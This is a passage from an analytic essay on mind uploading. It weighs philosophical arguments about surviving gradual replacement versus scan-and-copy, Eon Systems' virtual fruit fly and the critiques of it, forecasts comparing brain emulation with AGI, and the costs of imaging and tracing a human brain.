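Weber accepts that his view requires either a sharp cut-off or a range of borderline cases, but replies that the same is true of trees and heaps of sand. He suspects that survival seems all-or-nothing because people imagine it from the inside, where they can't picture a borderline case of having an experience. He concludes that a preference for gradual replacement is reasonable and that he would choose it himself, but he doesn't claim to have proved scan-and-copy fatal. In another paper, *The multiplicity objection against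 uploading optimism* (2025), he defends optimists against the complaint that one person can't become many digital versions, arguing that perhaps a person can.

No published answer to Weber's defence seems to have appeared yet, but Wiley's earlier essays suggest a possible one. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiley (2023) treats a person's identity as something abstract that a brain embodies, as a printed volume embodies a novel. On this view, if one brain leads to two people, each is an equal continuation of the original, and how quickly the new brain was made matters no more than how quickly a volume was printed. So the dispute is about whether people are more like novels or more like statues. Swapping examples hasn't settled it because everyone already agrees about what happens to novels and statues themselves.

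The question would still matter after a gradual upload. If a fire destroyed the artificial brain and a technician restored the person's files on another machine, that would be another case of scan-and-copy, and by Weber's reasoning she would have died. An upload who agreed with him would take little comfort in backups and would have good reason not to travel over a data link. She might still let copies of herself work for a firm, but she would regard them as other people.

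### Denying survival by either route

Other philosophers think neither procedure would save anyone. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could exist in many copies, as a book does. He thinks this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which treat a mind as a particular thing. Wiley agrees about what uploading requires but accepts the consequence. Weber reports that Goldwater doesn't count gradual replacement as uploading.

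Wang (2026) presents the pessimistic case as a dilemma. If the upload isn't conscious, its continuation is meaningless. If it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to the upload, not to the person who wanted to live on. The second half will persuade only those who already think the upload is someone else.

A different reason for pessimism is a theory, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, that experience depends on the particular electrical and chemical machinery of living neurons. Mandelbaum (2022) describes it in *Everything and More*. If the theory is true, gradual replacement isn't safer than scan-and-copy, because the patient would stop having experiences at some point during the operation, while her body carried on talking as before. Mandelbaum considers the theory one of the few serious candidates but doesn't claim that it is true.

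He points out that emulation could still produce AI even if nobody survived it. But he doubts this too, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and an upload without feelings might have no motive to do anything. Hanson's firm might then get no work from the upload, and its volunteer would not have survived. The objection is strongest against an upload made from a wiring diagram alone, which omits chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons behave. If the functional model reproduced the effects of those chemicals accurately, the upload should work as hard as the original did, whether or not it felt anything.

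### Linking the brain to its copy

Some researchers hope to avoid the dispute by joining the living brain to an artificial one, so that a person's experience spreads into the machine before her biological brain dies. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has the most detailed proposal. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a surgeon would separate the two halves of the brain, as surgeons already do for some severe epilepsy, and insert electrodes where the connecting fibres cross. The electrodes would join each half to an artificial hemisphere that starts out empty.

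According to Research Features' *Rethinking consciousness*, Watanabe expects this to preserve the person because he thinks the existing operation leaves two streams of consciousness, both of which continue from the original without any moment of death. He believes that scanning a dead brain would create someone else. His version might also satisfy Weber, because the artificial hemispheres would have been part of the patient's mind for some time before they had to function alone. However, they would first have to acquire her memories, and she would have to accept drastic brain surgery while still alive.

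Watanabe also wants to use the link to test whether machines can be conscious. On his University of Tokyo page, he proposes replacing one of a person's hemispheres with a machine. He says that if she sees the half of the visual field that the machine handles, she must conclude that the machine has visual consciousness. This doesn't quite follow, because her remaining hemisphere might see that half when the machine sends it signals, much as an eye does.

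Max Hodak, the founder of a neural-prosthetics company, expects that it will soon be possible to link two brains, and thinks this might avoid the break in continuity. SelfAwarePatterns' *Mind uploading and continuity*, a blog post about his idea, suggests linking a living brain to its own copy, so that the person might experience being both. It also describes practical problems with sharing memories. A brain has no port for loading them. A memory also consists of changes to a particular network of synapses, so it may mean something different in a copy whose network has since diverged. One brain could perhaps replay the signals that reached the other's senses, but this would take as long as the original experience. The link also requires a copy made while the person is alive and unharmed, so it would help only people with access to nondestructive scanning.

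### Who would agree to a scan

Doubts about survival matter more to a healthy person than to a dying one. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) discusses an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar called Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. Uploading destroys the person if Searle was right and may benefit her if he was wrong, but a healthy person can decline and go on living.

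A simple comparison shows how the wager changes with age and health. Let q be the chance that she survives the procedure, U the good years she would have as an upload and B the good years she would have without it. If she thinks only of herself and values each year equally, uploading is worthwhile when

qU > B, or q > B/U

Suppose an upload could expect 200 good years. Someone with 40 good years left should agree to be uploaded only if she thinks her chance of surviving is better than 20%. For someone with one year left, the threshold is only 0.5%. But the dying person may also be able to have her brain preserved and wait for a method she trusts.

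Surveys fit this pattern loosely. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* reports that an increasing number of people would upload if their bodies were dying. *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018) reports that Finnish participants generally disapproved of transferring a human mind to a computer, an android or a chimpanzee, but that those troubled by death were more favourable. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, which describes the same research, adds that older people condemned it more than younger people did, so the people closest to death are not necessarily the keenest. *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy's survey of 1,015 Americans, found more support for uploading among people who watched more science fiction, which suggests that familiarity also matters.

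These surveys are about uploading in general, so they can't show how many people would accept gradual replacement but refuse scan-and-copy. People may also approve of a procedure without being willing to undergo it. The philosophers' answers about teleportation are more relevant, since teleportation destroys the original body. But the philosophers were judging a thought experiment, and Chalmers, who leans towards the view that the person survives, would still hesitate.

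### Whether refusal slows scan-and-copy

Even very widespread refusal would do little to stop a firm that needs one person. If a proportion p of qualified people would agree, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one out of n accepts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of people would agree, the firm has to ask about 3/p people for a 95% chance of at least one acceptance. That is 300 people if 1% would agree, and 3,000 if 0.1% would. Asking 3,000 lawyers takes far less time than developing the scanner. A careful developer has a harder task. If it wanted 20 researchers from a field of 1,000, and 1% would agree, it could expect to find only ten, before checking whether any could be trusted with power.

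Refusal would therefore mostly change who is copied first. Some of the first people copied would think that a person is a pattern and expect to wake up in the computer. They might also be less troubled than most people by running many copies of themselves and deleting some, which would suit the firm and Shulman's superorganisms. Others would be dying, and their illness might have damaged the skills the firm wanted. If neither group included anyone suitable, a firm could turn to cryonics patients, as Hanson suggested. Competition might later replace these early uploads with more productive ones, but the early uploads would be the first to earn money and influence.

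People whose brains have been preserved can't refuse a scan unless they did so in advance. Chalmers notes that anyone who arranges to have her brain frozen can already leave instructions about what should happen to it. He thinks that reviving the brain itself would be like waking someone from a long coma, and that doctors could then upload her gradually. Someone who regards scan-and-copy as death could ask for revival and gradual uploading, and forbid a scan. Her instructions might not be obeyed decades later, particularly if a scan had become worth a great deal of money.

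Opposition could slow scan-and-copy much more if it changed the law. Voters who think the procedure kills its patients have a reason to ban it even for patients who consent, though the ban might not cover people who had already died. Beliefs about survival also affect funding, since people who want to live longer will pay for research only into methods they expect to survive. That would help gradual replacement, but a firm or government that wanted workers could still pay for scan-and-copy.

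Nondestructive scanning would remove most of the personal objection, because the volunteer would go on living whichever theory was right. She could think of the upload as a stranger with her memories and still agree to create it. Her remaining worries would be about how its owner treated it, whether it had a claim on her property and whether it would take her job.

Refusal might also decline once the first uploads were running. Chalmers expects that people who see friends and relatives behave normally during gradual uploading will come to believe that those friends and relatives have survived. A successful scan-and-copy upload would make the same impression, because it would remember signing the consent form and say that the procedure had worked. It would say so even if the original person had died, so its testimony couldn't settle whether that person had survived. Many people would probably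 still find it more convincing than a philosophical argument.

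## Whether AI will arrive before human emulation

Most of the arguments about upload routes change if AGI already exists when somebody first uploads a person. Hanson's firm would have little work to sell. Salamon's emulated researchers would arrive too late to prepare for AGI. Benson-Tilsen's worry that emulation research speeds up AI applies mainly to the years before AGI. AI would probably also do much of the development of whichever route people wanted.

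### Worm, fish, fly, mouse and human

Nobody has yet fully emulated any animal. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that an emulation needs a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, wiring that changes with experience, signals such as hormones, and some cells other than neurons. No existing model has all of these.

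| Animal | Wiring map | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Complete since 1986 | All 302 neurons, in a virtual body that crawls |
| Zebrafish larva | Software has traced several whole brains; people still had to correct the results in late 2025 | Basic models of the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | Complete | About 140,000 simplified neurons |
| Mouse | Parts of the brain only | About 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
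| Human | Small samples only | 86 billion simplified neurons with mostly guessed wiring |

In the leading worm model, BAAIWorm, the synapses never change, and the model doesn't represent any particular worm. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the mouse model covers roughly one in 1,400 of them.

The human entry in the table is less impressive than it looks. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. Existing computers can therefore run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but this one contained very little of the researcher's own wiring.

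Brain emulation research has progressed substantially since the 2008 roadmap. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 for recent fish maps, and the amount of data researchers can record from living brains has grown about a hundredfold. But no method can yet record every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of larger brains to become feasible long before comparable recordings do. Researchers would then have to work out what each cell does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

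### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal".

The brain model came from earlier academic work. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started with a map of a fly's brain and gave every neuron the same simple behaviour. A neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Between firings, the voltage v follows

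dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

Here V is the resting voltage, T sets how fast the neuron leaks, and g is the input it has recently received. Each time a neuron fires, it adds a fixed weight w to the g of every neuron it connects to. The weight depends on the number of synapses between the two cells, and is negative if the first cell inhibits the second. Because w never changes, the model cannot learn.

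Eon connected this brain model to an existing virtual body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
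4. The body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

The legs are moved by controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate a walking fly, and the brain model only signals when to start and where to turn. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work in a living fly, and that Eon's model contains none of them. It also argues that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, eat when it tastes sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon's own account acknowledges that the flickering visual neurons in the video are somewhat decorative and that the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

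Futurism reported that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The figure most likely comes from a test in the 2024 paper, which had no virtual body. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended part of its proboscis, or feeding tube. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause the movement, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, and 91 did not. The accuracy was therefore

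(10 + 91) / 106 ≈ 95%

Only 14 of the 106 types caused movement, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 92/106, or about 87%. The researchers' model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions they could test, and on 84% of those outside this experiment. Andregg's claim of "91% behavior accuracy" probably comes from the result for all 164 predictions. Neither percentage measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a living fly.

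The 2024 model still provides better evidence than anything in the video that wiring alone carries a lot of information about some reflexes. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of its connections, sugar signals reached the feeding neuron in only one of 100 trials, compared with every trial of the original model. The model also predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

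Eon released the video without a scientific paper. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model's code was public, but the new code connecting it to the body was not. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in the same way might make it walk, and that without details of the connection, nobody could tell whether Eon's model did better.

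In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues showed that realistic movement is weak evidence of a realistic brain. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body through an artificial neural network, trained that network, and got the fly to walk. Their reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted a stricter test. The team hadn't tried a random network in place of the worm's, and one reviewer suggested that the worm's crawling rhythm might have helped the fly to walk. The experiment doesn't show that wiring is unimportant.

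Some of the criticism came from Eon's own advisers and staff. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon adviser Kenneth Hayworth had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his complaint. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model was not a full copy of a fly and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

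### The complete male fly and what it leaves out

In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a larger map, showing the wiring of an adult male fly's brain and nerve cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Because it includes the nerve cord, modellers can now try to make a virtual fly walk with the fly's own circuits instead of a trained controller.

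MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years, even with AI doing much of the tracing. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take

44 × 86,000,000,000 / 166,700 ≈ 23 million years

Mapping a human brain therefore depends on software that needs almost no human correction. Better AI would bring emulation closer, but it might bring AGI closer too.

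Developers soon connected the male fly's wiring to video games. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they had to choose for themselves how the neurons fire, what the fly senses, which activity counts as an action and whether connections can change. It also mentions two early attempts to use the wiring in AI. The wiring did better than a rewired version on two artificial tasks in one attempt, but gave no consistent advantage in the other. These results are too mixed to settle the dispute between Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes over whether brain maps will help AI developers.

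Like any scan, the male fly's map contains no rules for learning. A modeller can add general rules, but would then need to check them against recordings of the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine one individual's wiring and activity as exceptionally rare. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* asks whether an upload carries a particular individual's memories or synaptic weights. Eon's fly has weights derived from one animal's synapse counts, but nobody has shown that they preserve anything the animal had learned. Andregg acknowledged that his fly can't form long-term memories.

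### Forecasts for emulation and AGI

Schons's estimates are among the most detailed recent forecasts for emulation. He calls them optimistic, and they assume that researchers first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons.

| First convincing emulation | Schons's estimate | With his error bars |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About $1 billion, in the 2030s | Up to about $10 billion, or ten years later |
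| Human | Tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s | Up to hundreds of billions, or 20 to 50 years later |

The range for human emulation therefore ends in the 2090s. Djbinder's memo suggests that even this forecast may describe a generic human brain with fixed connections. That reading is uncertain because Schons's requirements include changing connections. But he doesn't say that the first human emulation would preserve a particular person's memories and character, so an upload that did could take longer.

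Older forecasts are already out of date. In 2023, the research charity Wellcome estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human correction of the tracing alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, using better microscopy, coloured labels that tell neurons apart and AI that corrects the tracing. If he is right, the expected cost has fallen at least 70-fold in a few years, which is a good reason not to treat the late 2040s as a fixed date. But the saving applies only to mapping, and Schons doubts that AI can speed up every step of a long process that depends on handling living tissue.

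Forecasts for AGI vary even more widely. On the fast side, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. Going from a task that takes one working day to one that takes a working year requires about eight doublings, so at that pace it would take

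8 × 4 to 4.5 months = 32 to 36 months

An AI that could do a year's work unaided would not necessarily be AGI, and the trend could slow. But if the trend held for even half the time until the late 2040s, AI would have moved far beyond year-long tasks before Schons expects the first human emulation.

The slower forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert gives an 80% chance that by 2100 most of the panel will agree AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Together, the experts' two figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI in the looser sense used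 elsewhere in the debate could come sooner. The institute also says that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating AI progress.

Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and concludes that the likely dates for AGI and emulation barely overlap. That conclusion is too strong given the institute's figures. If AGI arrived around 2050 and emulation met Schons's optimistic date, emulation could come first by a few years. But this requires both a slow forecast for AI and an optimistic one for emulation to be right, and slow AI progress would probably delay emulation, which needs AI to trace neurons, correct maps and fit models. AGI is therefore more likely to come first.

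### How soon emulation could follow AGI

If AGI comes first, it might then deliver emulation quickly. Djbinder estimates how long scan-and-copy would take if a very capable AI were available tomorrow. Three steps remain slow because they depend on chemistry and living tissue:

1. **Functional model, 3 to 12 months.** Laboratories grow neurons, stimulate them and measure how they change. The neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Two rounds would be enough if computer simulations replaced most of the experiments, but the work might take three or four.
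2. **Mouse validation, 2 to 4 months.** Researchers scan at least one mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with that of real mice. If something is wrong, each new attempt takes weeks or months.
3. **Human scan, 2 to 4 months.** Technicians prepare, image and reconstruct a whole brain, with a very large number of machines working in parallel.

Added together, these ranges give

3 + 2 + 2 = 7 months, up to 12 + 4 + 4 = 20 months

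Djbinder estimates about six months in a very optimistic case, slightly below this sum, and says that more than a year is realistic. The six-month case would require about $10 billion of equipment and every step to succeed on the first attempt. In the memo's summary, Djbinder is more cautious and suggests that emulation could follow AGI by several years, but probably not by several months.

The functional model could take much less time to build if AI improved molecular simulations. Simulating a synapse's molecules to work out how it changes now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as doing the experiment. A much better algorithm could make simulation cheaper than experiment, though djbinder thinks researchers would still need at least one round of real experiments to check the results. Nobody knows how many measurements the model requires. One million would cost about $100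 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion.

Some of the work can also overlap. Factories could build the microscopes, and laboratories could scan the first mice, while the neurons were still maturing. A reckless developer could even scan a person before the mouse tests had finished. If one round of experiments took three months and the mouse tests took one more, with the human scan running alongside them, the whole process would take about four months. But if the mouse tests showed that the scan should have recorded some other molecule, the scan would already have destroyed the person's brain, along with the missing information.

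Checking whether the emulation learns properly is the hardest step to shorten, because errors may take weeks or months to appear and the original animal is no longer alive for comparison. A careful project would probably repeat the tests in monkeys before scanning a person, though a government in a hurry might not.

The estimate also assumes more than AGI, because Djbinder imagines a superintelligence that makes tracing almost free and designs experiments far better than people can. A first AGI only as good as a competent scientist would still help enormously, because its owners could run many copies, but the delay might be several years. It would be longer still if nobody with enough money wanted emulations, or if the law forbade killing a volunteer for a scan.

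Emulation research done before AGI would save little of this time. Djbinder guesses that it would shorten the later work by about half a month if AGI were three years away, one month if it were five, two if it were ten and three if it were twenty. The AI would redo most of the research, and a brain map made too early might not record the molecules that the functional model needs. These guesses assume that the AI is superintelligent. Years of earlier neuroscience would help an AGI much more if it were no better than its human colleagues.

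A patient with a preserved brain could easily wait an extra year or two. But a delay that long could ruin Salamon's project, because developers might use the same AI to build a much more powerful one before the first emulated researcher started work.

### How emulation could still come first

The strongest case for emulation arriving before AI assumes a long halt in AI development. If governments stopped work on more capable AI while emulation research continued, emulation would eventually overtake AI. Suppose that AGI would otherwise arrive between 2031 and 2036, in line with djbinder's 5 to 10 years, and that human emulation arrives in 2048. The halt would then have to delay AGI by 12 to 17 years. If Schons's error bars are right and emulation arrives between 2068 and 2098, the delay would have to be 32 to 67 years.

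Such a ban would also be difficult to design. Emulation researchers need good AI to trace neurons and fit their models, so a ban on all advanced AI would slow them down as well. A ban that allowed specialised tools would have to stop people from using them to build AGI. And if Byrnes is right that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI, the ban would be hardest to maintain just before emulation succeeded.

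Djbinder considers a different halt, which would begin after some form of AGI exists and stop developers from making it more powerful. AI could then help develop emulation, and the halt might need to last only a year or two. Emulation would arrive after AGI but before superintelligence.

Funding could also change the order. Emulation probably receives tens of millions of dollars a year at most, while AI receives hundreds of billions, around 10,000 times as much. Djbinder accepts that spending on that scale would bring emulation forward, but doubts that anyone will spend that much on it before AGI. The field also could not use that much money quickly, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

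A third possibility is that emulation is easier than most neuroscientists expect. Andregg takes his fly as evidence that wiring matters more than the details of each neuron, and his co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross says that emulating a mouse is now a question "of scale, not of kind". One commenter on the essay about Eon's fly suggested that errors in modelling neurons might matter less in a much larger network, because its cells may be more interchangeable than those in a network of 100 neurons, where each may have its own job.

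Another commenter replied that random errors tend to cancel out, while a missing chemical signal affects the whole brain in the same direction. For example, a tiny dose of LSD can transform a person's experience. The 2024 fly model gives this reply some support, because it failed to predict the role of one type of neuron that apparently depends on a slower kind of chemical signal, which the model left out. The first commenter answered that tests on small groups of living cells could reveal such errors early. Nobody will know who is right until someone tries the approach on a larger brain.

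According to The Decoder, Eon planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse within two years. Schons thinks that mapping a mouse brain alone would take about five years, so success by March 2028 would be strong evidence that emulation is moving much faster than he expects. A mouse that merely walked around a virtual room would not be strong evidence of this, for the same reasons that Eon's fly wasn't.

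More gradual evidence would begin with the emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's or a fish's, which Schons's dates depend on. The most convincing test would be whether the emulation learns a new task as the original animal did. A complete map of a mouse brain in the early 2030s, for about the $100 million he estimates, would also suggest that his schedule is realistic. Evidence of a halt in AI would be an agreement among the leading countries, inspections that could detect secret training, and several years in which nobody released or secretly built a more capable system. Pauses of a few weeks at individual companies would not give emulation the decades it will probably need.

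## Which upload route could work first

Schons's estimate of a human emulation by the late 2040s is for scan-and-copy. Researchers can estimate dates and costs for that route because most of its steps already work on small pieces of tissue. Nondestructive scanning and gradual replacement depend on instruments that nobody has built, so the best way to compare the routes is by what each still lacks.

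### Imaging a preserved brain

A scan has to separate the thinnest nerve fibres, about 50 nanometres wide, from their neighbours. Zanichelli and colleagues put the usual requirement at 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything less than about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers get round this limit by using electrons instead of light, or by enlarging the tissue.

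Electron microscopes scan each section of the brain with a beam of electrons, after technicians have stained the tissue with heavy metals. The fastest machines split the beam into 91, and each beam scans its own patch. Downtime and changes of sample limit the long-run average to between 100 and 200 million voxels a second. At the higher rate, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, 20 machines would need about four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times larger, so it would take

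20 × 4 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,200 machines, which at $0.5–10 million each would cost between $10 billion and $190 billion.

Expansion microscopy makes the tissue bigger. Technicians embed a fixed sample in a gel, loosen the tissue chemically and add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the tissue's molecules apart, so a light microscope can distinguish features that used to be too close together. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the same sample, which supplies some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. A method called LICONN expands mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction and resolves details of roughly 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Its developers imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so one microscope could cover

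0.001 × 8,760 / 6.5 ≈ 1.35 cubic millimetres a year

and a human brain would take

1,200,000 / 1.35 ≈ 890,000 microscope-years

This is much worse than electron microscopy, but LICONN used a standard, fairly cheap microscope that captured 17 million voxels a second. A newer system called ExA-SPIM, which costs $175,000–250,000, captures 946 million, or about 56 times as many. If it could image LICONN's samples at that speed, the total would fall to

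890,000 / 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

A ten-year scan would then need 1,600 microscopes, for about $280–400 million.

Nobody has yet shown that the combination works. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of about 250 × 250 × 750 nanometres, in tissue expanded fourfold. With 16-fold expansion, this would improve to about 60 × 60 × 190 nanometres, which is still three or four times coarser than LICONN's resolution. Matching LICONN would require expanding the tissue 50- to 60-fold, or using a much sharper lens without losing speed. If technicians also had to stain and image every sample seven times to identify enough proteins, the work would take 112,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000. LICONN's developers have partly addressed this by training software to predict where some synaptic proteins are from the structural image alone.

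Dalrymple's 2023 cost estimate implied about six million microscope-years, largely because he assumed microscopes less than a tenth as fast as LICONN has since achieved. At the other extreme, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome claimed at the 2023 workshop, according to Foresight Institute, that a project could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. But even with the untested combination, the microscopes alone would cost at least $2.8 billion for a one-year scan.

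X-rays can pass through much thicker samples. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to scan a human brain in 2.3 years. But its resolution of 300 nanometres is suitable for mapping cells and long fibres, not synapses. Expanding the brain 15-fold in each dimension first would solve that problem, but the brain's volume would grow 3,375-fold. Even at 12 times the present speed, which SYNAPSE hopes to reach, the scan would take about 640 years of beam time. In *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, Collins (2026) reports what he believes are the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. They show cell bodies but not the fibres between them, because the stain also stuck to other material.

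### Tracing the neurons

Most of the cost of mapping a brain comes from correcting errors made by the tracing software, which sometimes splits one neuron or merges two. In its 2023 report, Wellcome estimated that correcting a map of a mouse brain by hand would take around 100,000 person-years with the technology available then. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, hopes to remove most of this work. Its co-founder Andrew Payne breaks down Wellcome's costs in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) and says how much he expects to save.

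| Step | Wellcome's estimate for one mouse | Saving E11 expects | Cost after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10-fold | $30 million |
| Aligning the images and tracing by software | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
| Human correction | $7–21 billion | No separate figure | Depends on the software |

E11's main tool is the protein barcode. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe how it works:

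1. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 proteins.
2. Each neuron picks up a few of the viruses at random and fills itself with the matching proteins. There are 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations.
3. Technicians slice the brain, expand the tissue fivefold, and stain, photograph and wash it seven times to find out which proteins each cell contains.
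4. Software uses the combinations to tell neighbouring neurons apart, and to rejoin pieces of the same neuron even where some tissue is missing.

In the pilot study, 80% of cells had a combination that no other cell shared. Before making a mistake, the software could follow a neuron about eight times as far as it could with single-colour images. This result applies only to neurons the viruses had labelled in 0.01 cubic millimetres of tissue, and a whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger.

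Payne forecasts that the total cost will fall at least 100-fold, from $8–22 billion to $80–220 million. Schons's figure of $100 million for a mouse is in the same range. But if imaging and software cost at least $38 million, a budget of $100 million leaves at most $62 million for human correction. That would pay for roughly 300 to 900 person-years instead of 100,000, at the $70,000–210,000 per person-year that Wellcome's figures imply.

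Better tracing software might make up much of the difference. According to Asimov Press, Google's PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a person's work with the software's help, a mouse brain would take

5 × 10^11 / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

or about 3,700 person-years. If barcodes cut this eightfold, it would fall to about 460, which is within the budget. Nobody has shown that the two gains multiply, though, and a neuron that software can follow eight times as far doesn't necessarily need an eighth of the correction.

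At that rate, a human brain would still take about 1.1 million person-years. Schons estimates that reconstructing a mouse neuron now costs more than $1,000. A human brain project with a budget of tens of billions of dollars could spend less than $1 per neuron, so the software would have to work almost without supervision.

Barcodes may also be hard to use in people. Only living neurons can make the barcode proteins, so researchers would have to infect nearly all of a volunteer's neurons with a virus before killing her for the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a promising virus, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

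### Scanning a living brain

Nondestructive scanning would have to capture the same detail without slicing or staining the brain. Light scatters so much in the brain that microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can scan the whole brain, but its resolution is much too coarse. Even a voxel a tenth of a millimetre wide would contain about 140,000 synapses. X-rays can resolve a synapse in dead tissue, but the doses are so damaging that researchers embed the samples in radiation-resistant resin. A living brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath. Surgeons who record from single neurons already have to correct for this movement, and a scanner would have to correct for it to within a few nanometres.

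Getting the data out of the head is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Spread over a year, the two petabytes or so that describe a brain's wiring would come to

1.7 × 10^16 bits / 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 540 million bits a second

which a fast internet connection can carry. But a microscope produces pictures, not a finished description, and the pictures of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill at least two zettabytes, about a million times as much. Sending them out within a year would take over 60 terabytes a second. To avoid this, something inside the brain would have to measure each synapse and transmit only the result.

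One idea is "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered through the tissue that communicate by ultrasound. Zanichelli and colleagues think no foreseeable technology could record all of a mouse's neurons at once, and mention neural dust as the only speculative exception. Dalrymple told the 2023 workshop that he didn't expect it to work for uploading. Schons thinks reliable whole-brain recording in a mouse may not happen until late this century, if at all. Even that would show when neurons fire but not how strong each synapse is, so researchers would have to infer synapse strengths.

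Another problem with a slow scan is that the brain keeps learning during it. If sensors took a year to cover the brain, the earliest measurements would be a year out of date by the end. The sensors would have to stay in place and keep updating their records, which would make them very similar to the devices that gradual replacement needs.

### What gradual replacement needs

Chalmers's nanotransfer replaces one neuron at a time, but an engineer might prefer to replace small regions. In either case, the devices would have to

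- reach every part of the brain without damaging what is around them;
- sense all the inputs that matter, including chemical ones;
- imitate how the original responds, and how it changes over months and years;
- take over its outputs, so that the remaining neurons receive the signals they expect;
- run for decades without overheating the brain or wearing out.

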